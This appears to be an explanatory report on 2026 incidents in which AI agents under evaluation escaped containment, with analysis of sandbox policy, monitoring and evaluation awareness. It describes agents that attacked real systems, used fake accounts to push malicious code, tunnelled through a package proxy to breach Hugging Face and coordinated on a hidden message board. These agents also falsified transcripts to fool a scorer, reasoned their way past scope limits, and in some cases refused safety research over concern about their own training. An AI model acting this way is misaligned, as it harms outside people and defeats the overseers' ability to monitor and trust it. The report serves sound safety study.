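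In the Mythos 5 run, an enforced allowlist of the exercise's own machines would have produced a denial by about action 30, when the agent first reached the internet. The agent published its package at around action 1,400. The allowlist would have to apply to traffic from the target machines as well as from the agent's sandbox. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 both reached the internet through machines they were supposed to attack, so a rule on the agent's own container would not have detected that traffic.

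AISI's case is harder because the worst behaviour took place on GitHub, which an agent that has to download tools will probably need. A list of permitted sites that included GitHub would have allowed the malicious code change. To block it, a proxy would have to inspect the requests and distinguish fetching code from submitting it, as OpenShell's read-only rule is meant to do.

### Four causes

AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One is the decision to disable the models' cyber classifiers. Four others were present in both cases: open egress, unstated scope, tasks that were or seemed unsolvable, and a lack of live monitoring.

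None of the harm could have happened without open internet access. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But that access doesn't explain why some agents attacked strangers and others did not. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the agents had the same internet access but took no unsanctioned action that AISI could find.

The evidence that scope matters is stronger because Anthropic tested it. Researchers inserted a message into the Mythos 5 transcript, near points where the agent did harm, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Without the message, it never stopped. With Opus 4.7, a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted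 cut the share of reruns in which the agent accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those it only read pages. An explicit prohibition in a message from the operator cut the share to zero.

A scope statement at the top of the prompt may restrain an agent less than testers hope, because by the end of a 30-hour run the agent has taken hundreds of actions since reading it. AISI's prompt named systems that were out of scope, and agents still targeted real people. Irregular's instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses but didn't say what was off limits.

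Several agents also had tasks they could not complete, or thought they could not. The research model's target had shut down, and Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target. At AISI, a mistake in the prompt sometimes led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness broke the command for doing so, and it tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic offered the research model a way to end the task without penalty, the model used it in every rerun, within four turns of the point where it had found its target down.

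This explanation does not cover every case either, because in some AISI runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

The lack of live monitoring let later unsanctioned actions happen, though it didn't cause the first one in any run. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation itself. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished, and the early Opus 4.6 incident went unnoticed for months.

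### Bad test design or bad conduct?

Willison found the AISI agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that they had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. This view has considerable merit, because the agents were told to attack and test designers deliberately make the targets look real. The prompts in Irregular's tests were false, and one of the fictional companies shared its name with a real one. Models from three competing developers attacked real systems in Irregular's tests, which suggests a flaw in the tests more than a quirk of one model.

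Irregular's version of the argument is weaker. Most advanced models could have broken into the real site, but that shows only that the attack required little skill. It does not explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognised as real.

A false prompt can't excuse the AISI agent either, because AISI deliberately gave it internet access and does not report telling it that it had none. According to iTnews, the agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have treated the developers there as part of the scenario. Internet access explains how it could contact a maintainer, but not why it invented a second reviewer to discredit someone who had correctly identified malware. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its own four incidents, so AISI's case is worse in that respect.

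Evidence also suggests that training affects this conduct. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version, largely because employees found it much more usable, and is now reasonably confident that leaving out those exercises was a mistake. In a later comparison, it scored models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8. Both versions faced the same test scenarios, so the design of the test cannot account for the gap.

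How much of the blame belongs to the test and how much to the agent differs from case to case. The case of the early Opus 4.6 comes closest to a pure failure of test design, because the agent repeatedly tried to stop and the harness prevented it, though it then broke into a stranger's machine without asking whether it was allowed to. Opus 4.7 saw a misleading name and responded well to clear signs that it lacked permission, but it never looked for such signs itself. The two Mythos 5 cases are the hardest to blame on the tests. In one, stronger evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the agent did. In the other, the agent deceived real people for more than a day, although AISI still cannot say how far it understood that they were real.

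## Why did a restricted network fail to contain OpenAI's test agents?

The agents at AISI and in Irregular's tests went online through a connection that was already open. OpenAI's agents had no such connection, but during a hacking test inside the company in July 2026, they found flaws in an internal service they had permission to use and reached the internet through it. They then compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

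The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to obtain a flag. OpenAI switched off its cyber classifiers for the test, as is usual. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The policy on paper

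In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described "a highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install packages. Each run had its own container with a command line and other ordinary tools, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Packages came through Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads them from public registries, keeps copies and passes them on. OpenAI hosted Artifactory itself, so containers could get packages without contacting a public registry.

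This was much stricter than the toughest policy in Boundary-Bench, which let agents connect to 205 outside domains. Other research at the company ran under looser rules. OpenAI says in its technical report that the rules varied with the task, and that some training and testing also had access to web pages through a controlled cache.

### A permitted service is part of the boundary

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory itself had internet access, because it had to fetch packages from somewhere. In outline, the policy looked like this:

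| Connection | Verdict | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's container to a public website | deny | keep the agent offline |
| Agent's container to Artifactory | allow | install packages |
| Artifactory to the internet | allow | fetch packages it does not yet hold |

The first row shows that the agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could still have a path to it through a chain of permitted connections, and the second and third rows together form one. The agents stayed offline only because Artifactory was supposed to fetch packages for them and do nothing else. Once they found flaws that removed this restriction, they could reach the internet through it.

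Artifactory's makers designed it to distribute software, but it had in effect become an enforcement point. It fell short of the standards for a reference monitor because it is a large program that is hard to verify and because the agents were able to tamper with it.

The arrangement also obscured where the agents' requests went. At the edge of the container, a request to an outside website looked like an allowed connection to an internal address. Only a record of Artifactory's outgoing traffic could show the real destination. In July, the first outside page that the agents reached was a public bug tracker for an open-source project. A firewall outside Artifactory that permitted only package registries would probably have denied that request, and the denial would have been hard to dismiss as routine. OpenAI now concedes that blocking direct access was not enough, and has since restricted indirect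 routes for high-risk tests.

The policy also failed to keep the runs apart. OpenAI had given many runs the same Artifactory login, and the agents could write files there. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory served as a message board. OpenAI points out that this took no hacking, because the agents used the login they had been given. The policy allowed every write because it restricted which service the agents could use but not what they could store there.

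A shared message board undermines a benchmark even if no agent reaches the internet, because the score is supposed to measure what an agent can do alone. These agents were passing each other findings, files and tools.

Isolation failed too. On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around their sandbox. In AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for this kind of breakout, models could exploit known weaknesses in containers.

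### Six signals

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. The table follows its technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date | Signal | What staff knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observes an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | Agents had an unauthorised channel and unauthorised internet access | Training and testing continue |
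| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep, a search for machines and services that respond, inside the research network | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity, and an alert follows | Someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI takes it offline, revokes logins, blocks the known flaw and rebuilds it; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
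| 9 July | Outbound controls deny an agent's direct connection to the internet | OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed | The agent goes online through Artifactory |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory | The activity came from ExploitGym runs | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Login details in the agents' files match ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | The two companies were probably investigating the same incident | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym completely and cuts off access to Artifactory |

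The team that made the observation in late May had seen both parts of the problem more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But when Artifactory failed in July, the people leading the response did not know that the message board existed or what it meant. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. A research team may treat an agent that leaves notes for other agents as a curiosity, while a security team may see only the odd traffic it expects from such a test.

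The advice on 27 June to let the run continue is harder to explain, and OpenAI gives no reason for it. The alert was correct, and the responders traced it to the right test and worked out how the agents were using Artifactory. Port sweeps are normal in hacking tests, and the on-call staff may have thought this one was too, but the research network was not among the targets. They also seem not to have known that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before. Responders found evidence of that only on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service and caused an outage.

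OpenAI then removed the shared login from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new Artifactory failed with errors. Those errors were some reason to think the repair had worked, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

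Agents were online again six minutes after midnight on 8 July, within a day or so of the restart. The responders had closed a flaw, but the agents could still use Artifactory, and Artifactory could still use the internet, so one more unknown flaw was enough to give the agents access again. Erasing the board also did not remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the first board and the unauthorised internet access existed, and its agents soon found another way to leave messages.

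The control worked correctly when it issued the denial on 9 July. The agent that triggered it had already broken out of its container, so the denial was potentially valuable evidence. But it blocked only one route for one agent. Other agents had already been online for more than a day, and the blocked agent then took the same route they had. A single denial is also easy to miss, since even harmless coding agents can trigger many, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents.

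A denial stops one action and an alert stops none, so any further containment depends on someone who understands what the denial or alert means and has the authority and tools to stop the run. In late May, some people had that understanding, but it did not reach the incident responders. On 27 June, people who could have recommended a stop were informed, but they advised against one. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody was monitoring the run on 9 July.

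### From the breach to the shutdown

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the activity and cut off their access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's next alert.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own agents' role only on 20 July, because of an alert about their continuing activity inside its own network.

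On 19 July, responders stopped the first runs about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents gained control of a machine in OpenAI's research infrastructure and read hundreds of stored secrets, such as login keys. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but it then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. A tester who has never practised stopping a test may not know where all of the test's agents are running.

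OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a summary published the same day that they "should have". The second wording is easier to defend, given how much the responders knew on 27 June.

OpenAI may have accepted the risk of inadequate monitoring after its own staff pointed it out. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from 29 September. The Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times had seen the messages, but the employees are anonymous and the reproduced passage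 does not identify the tests they meant.

### How much warning would better monitoring give?

Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to check models' written reasoning for misconduct. The monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

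The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it was made in hindsight. OpenAI reviewed the incident with monitors it had improved to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in it. Such monitors will do better than ones that were not prepared for that behaviour. OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms, which are a particular problem in hacking tests.

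Even if the estimate is right, the page might have come after the agents were online. They regained internet access about three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, so a page "more than a day" ahead could have arrived up to two days after the network boundary failed. In that case, it might still have protected Hugging Face, but it would have been too late to keep the test inside its environment.

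The bigger uncertainty is how staff would have responded. The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks' notice, but the run continued. Another alert helps only if the person who receives it treats an agent outside its permitted area as a reason to stop. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule probably matters more than making the monitor more sensitive.

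### The METR and Redwood review

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis.

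The review's account of the main events matches OpenAI's. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both accounts also attribute the failure to tasks that the agents could not solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Stuck agents began searching their environment for another way to pass, and Artifactory was one of the few services they could reach.

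The accounts differ more on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first said the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labeled about 60 as mainly seeking the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The reviewers did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap.

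By August, OpenAI's summary described both motives. The agents' belief was false, since OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing. The difference in motive matters for test design because keeping the solutions off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason to break in.

The most important disagreement for this topic is over whether tampering affected the record. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, contained falsified tool calls, in which the command or output shown differed from the real one. The agents were practising ways to deceive a scorer they imagined. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

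Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log from the one the reviewers received, but neither account explains this. The falsified entries the reviewers found were small, obvious experiments, and the same transcripts showed the agents preparing them. More skilful tampering could have escaped notice. A transcript is therefore weaker evidence than a log kept entirely outside the agent's reach, because the agent may be able to reach the component that carries out tool calls. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning, so in this case it was a more reliable guide than the list of commands. For Mythos 5, the reasoning was less reliable than the commands and misled Anthropic's monitors.

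The review has two serious limits. The reviewers had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out, and they caught it making errors and describing the agents too charitably. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the reviewers say they flagged any important cuts.

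The review's scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, and everything before 26 June. The review therefore cannot confirm what the internal team observed in May, why the run continued on 27 June, or whether the current monitoring would have given a day's warning. The public evidence on all three points is OpenAI's own account.

Wijk and colleagues also checked whether any agents tried to warn a person. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to report. Testers could give agents a simple way to report problems, but nobody tried that here, and agents that were working together to cheat might not have used it.

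## Do agents behave in a test sandbox as they would outside it?

In the incidents of July 2026, several agents treated real people and companies as part of a simulation. An agent that makes this mistake may do things it would avoid if it knew that someone could get hurt. Conversely, an agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary work.

If an agent realizes that a test network is fake and attacks it because it correctly believes the attacks are harmless, the test will overstate the danger. If the agent holds back because it suspects a test, the result will understate the danger.

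In hacking tests, the prompt usually tells the agent that it is in an exercise. Its behavior can then depend on what it thinks the testers want to learn. It has a reason to attack if it thinks they are scoring its hacking, but a reason to hold back if it thinks they are checking its alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting its limits.

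### What an agent can learn from inside a sandbox

Even without internet access, an agent can work out where it is. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent. AISI staff put it in a sandbox, blocked external network access except for internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it.

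The agent identified AISI by name, along with the cloud provider and the hardware. It worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings and reconstructed how AISI's internal proxy handles requests to models. One request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned for its own research, and the agent used them to build an accurate timeline of the institute's research themes. The agent concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

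Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. A file policy may not help much, because ordinary programs need some of the files that identify the tester. OpenShell, for example, leaves `/etc` readable for that reason, and Linux keeps network settings there. Denying access to such files could break the sandbox, so a tester would have to put neutral names in them.

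The experiment shows what an agent can find out when asked to look, which may be much more than it would notice while working on another task. But some agents investigate without being asked, as the research model in Irregular's tests did.

An agent might still recognize a test after every clue is removed because, as UK AISI points out, an empty environment can itself suggest a test. A working programmer's computer is full of old projects and half-finished notes. A strict sandbox policy may also add clues, such as an error message that cites a policy rule or a network on which only a package registry responds.

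An agent that recognises a capability test could also deliberately do badly to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. The verdict record would be little help in detecting this, because an agent that doesn't try triggers no denials.

Testers can instead make the environment look more like a real workplace. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a test that imitated an AI company using the model as a coding assistant, to see whether the model would sabotage safety research. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, the model's autonomy and whether the model faced replacement. AISI tested four models and found no confirmed instances of sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, partly out of concern about involvement in their own training.

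Without prompting, none of the models could reliably distinguish the simulated sessions from records of real use. When AISI prompted Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 to consider the question, both could distinguish tests from deployment. Without such prompting, the early Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5. A model that never mentions a test may therefore still be able to recognise one.

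AISI built these scenarios with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model simulates another's environment. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic because models had been recognising them as tests. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model had not mentioned being tested, but acknowledged that this was far from enough.

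### Replaying AISI's incident

AISI's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident to test whether a false belief had caused the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

The replays started from a summary of the agent's history, which the harness substitutes when the full history becomes too long for the model to process. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code change, edited it and let the model continue from there. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's tool calls, so the model's actions could not reach a real person. In separate runs, the researchers stopped and asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

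The researchers first replaced words such as "persona" and "sim", which the original summary used for real people. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

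"Continued" here includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. The model started each run partway through an attack, with a summary that described its plan. That summary also contained the instruction not to attack, which an operator would normally put in the prompt, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. In Anthropic's experiments, a prohibition from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 completely, so the 3 runs in 25 are a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would disobey an operator.

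But mistaking real people for simulated ones cannot fully explain the attack, because the model continued even in situations where, when asked, it correctly said the person was real. The researchers think Mythos 5 was engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. The table shows how often some of them appeared in Mythos 5's answers.

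| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | Many human programmers use Claude |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | So do many real profiles |
| The exercise must be solvable | 34% | It assumes that attacking the maintainer is the intended solution |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

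Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued with the task.

In the main comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

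Only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, included any reasoning about real-world harm. A tester who asks a model whether an action would be harmful is therefore prompting reasoning that the model may never do while working. Models that stopped the attack typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

### Why the newer models are hard to judge

The replays all came from one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 other simulated hacking challenges. In each, the agent had a permitted target and a summary of its earlier failed attempts. The researchers measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When it held back, they examined its written reasoning to see why.

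| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
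| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

A low attack rate isn't always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mainly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, and might have attacked more often with more space.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 look much better, and they give the right reasons for their behavior. But they also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment, although the question may have prompted the idea. The researchers also read the replays by hand and found that models that suspected such a test generally did not attack, which might partly explain Opus 5.5's good record.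 They therefore cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Suspicion of being tested could fully explain Mythos 5.1's low attack rate only if the model suspected a test in almost every run. Suppose it never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks as readily as Mythos 5, in about 60% of runs. To produce the observed overall rate of 0.3%, it would have to suspect a test in roughly 199 runs out of 200. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs and never attacked in those, its attack rate in the others would be about 3%, which is still a large improvement on 60%.

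This probably means that something besides suspicion has changed, but the second estimate would rest on a single attack in about 30 runs where the model did not appear to suspect a test. Those runs may also differ from real work in ways that matter. And a model may suspect a test without writing it down, so nobody knows the true share of runs in which it does.

Models that recognise an attack as wrong may also be more likely to suspect a test. A scenario in which the only apparent way forward is to attack a stranger looks like an alignment test partly because the attack is so obviously wrong. Therefore, even though suspicious models attack less, this doesn't prove that their suspicion stops them.

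Anthropic analysed the same incident independently. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation from its own incidents. Extra practice on impossible tasks reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5, but that evidence also comes from test scenarios.

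GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate, by contrast, might overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still count its attacks as violations because its instructions put those targets out of scope whether or not they were real.

They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models sometimes say this when it is false. According to an OpenAI figure they cite, a model showed such a belief in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. That share is small, but the traffic came from real work. The AISI and Anthropic incidents show how much harm an agent might do in one such case.

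### Siren

AISI's simulator only imitated a computer, so the models could notice that it wasn't real. Anthropic's Siren evaluation uses working sandboxes that its designers weakened on purpose, and it gives agents routine tasks rather than hacking challenges. Each scenario places something outside the sandbox that would help the agent finish its task (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Anthropic now runs Siren on every new Claude model before release.

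Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the bait might be a login credential, a file or a simulated internet service. Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, none of which give the agent permission to leave. Some scenarios apply pressure, for example with a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards its products normally include.

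Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and "misaligned use", which means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. A strict policy would stop the agent at the first step, so the record would include the denial but not what the agent would have done next. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), Siren can let the agent continue because the weak sandbox runs inside a stronger one. This is similar to using observe mode inside a second boundary.

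The four newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use followed in only 0.6 to 1.6% of all scenarios. At most about one in 13 of the scenarios where they reached outside ended in misaligned use, so counting denials would greatly exaggerate their misconduct. Misaligned use was much more common in the older models, occurring in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

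Faisal also reports results from a separate escape evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and slightly above 3% for both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the details of one test. But both evaluations are designed to tempt the agent, so their rates are not estimates of how often agents escape in ordinary use.

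Evaluation awareness also makes these results harder to interpret. According to *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post about the findings, Anthropic cautions that the newer models may be more careful because they suspect a test. 杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models improved, although its researchers think that training on examples and tasks involving boundaries may have helped. Routine work probably looks less like an alignment test than a hacking challenge does, but a capable model might still become suspicious if a password is missing and another one is conveniently within reach.

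### What stating the rules changes

Anthropic then changed the instructions and tools in the same scenarios. This is informative because the model stays the same, so a difference in its behaviour must come from the setup. Faisal gives these effects on how often the models reached outside:

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | changed by at most 6 percentage points |
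| Remove text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and list what it had checked | 23 to 26 points lower in five of the six models |
| Add a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox | 7 to 33 points lower |
| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules about its boundary | 68 to 96% lower |

The last row is a relative reduction and the others are in percentage points, so it cannot be compared directly with them. The newest models reached outside in at most about 2% of scenarios under the stated rules. One of those rules required the agent to stop and say so if it had not received something the task needed.

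The second row may be the most useful for testers. Pressure had little effect, but instructions to search thoroughly had a large one. A tester could easily include such instructions without thinking of them as permission to leave the sandbox, and in a hacking test they may seem necessary to get the agent's best effort. An agent that crosses an unstated boundary while following them has made a less serious error than one that ignores a stated limit.

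The reporting tool lets an agent report a flaw instead of exploiting it or giving up. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents saw no obvious way to report what was happening. Siren suggests that a reporting tool can help, although its agents had routine tasks and were not working together to cheat.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which an AI system checks an agent's actions before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96 to 100% of the cases of misaligned use in offline replays. A replay can show whether the checker would have blocked a recorded action, but not what the agent would have tried next. The block rate also doesn't show how many harmless actions the checker would stop.

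With stated rules, auto mode and the reporting tool combined, the six models reached outside the sandbox in 0 to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of them and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Anthropic stresses that these measures do not replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

OpenAI's models also behave differently under their normal instructions. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident without its production system prompts or automatic review. The company found that its production harness and system prompt could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the prompt's wording. With tens of thousands of agents running, even a rate one hundredth as high could produce several serious cases.

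### What does a test measure once the rules are stated?

Siren measures whether an agent recognises unexplained limits when no rules are stated, and whether it follows instructions when they are. Both abilities matter outside testing because some users write careful rules and others write none.

Adding rules can make a test more realistic if the finished product will have the same rules. In that case, testing the model without its usual system prompt exaggerates the product's risk. But results from a test with rules may not apply when a customer writes a different prompt, or in a long run when the rules are far back in the agent's history. In Anthropic's replays of its Mythos 5 incident, a scope message lost much of its effect after three more turns.

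Telling agents the policy also changes how to interpret a denial. Boundary-Bench never told its agents about the policy, so an agent that tried a blocked address might have been finding out what was available. If the prompt had listed the permitted addresses, the same denial would be better evidence that the agent had ignored or forgotten a limit.

The rules might also affect a capability score. A rule against leaving the exercise doesn't block any legitimate route to the flag, but it could make an agent hesitate to try attacks that the tester wants to see. Siren's tasks were ordinary software work, so its results don't show whether this happens in hacking tests.

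Agents may also behave better under stated rules partly because they suspect they are being watched. A prompt that names the sandbox and lists six forbidden ways of leaving it may lead an agent to infer that someone is checking for escapes. Comparing runs with and without the rules shows how much the rules help, but not whether the agent would follow them if it were sure that nobody was checking.

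In a weak sandbox without clear rules, misaligned use by Mythos 5 occurred in 25.8% of scenarios. Anthropic's combined measures, which included rules, a checker and a way to report problems, cut this to 0.1% without changing the model. Each figure depends largely on the setup, so a tester who reports either one without describing the setup gives an incomplete result.

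## How should testers choose a policy for a given test?

AISI published its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025, with a protocol to help testers decide how much isolation an evaluation needs. AISI's protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling: which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code at all.
- Host: how well the sandbox stops the model from escaping to the machine underneath or damaging it.
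- Network: which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

The axes are separate because a test can need a lot of one kind of isolation and little of another. A model that can only call a calculator needs little host isolation, while an agent with a full command line needs a lot, even on a machine with no network.

Each axis apparently has numbered levels. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, a comparison of five sandbox products, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) cite AISI's label "T0.H2.N2", whose letters match tooling, host and network. They explain it as a single operator running untrusted code on its own infrastructure. This explanation describes whom the operator trusts but not which tools or addresses the code may use, so testers who report such a label should write out the rules behind it.

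The toolkit provides three kinds of sandbox: Docker containers for getting started, Kubernetes for larger environments that grow and shrink with demand, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI leaves the choice to a senior responsible owner and a technical lead, who decide case by case. The later Engineering Playbook, AISI's guide to building an evaluation platform, also matches containment to the risk of the work, in a layer called "Isolate".

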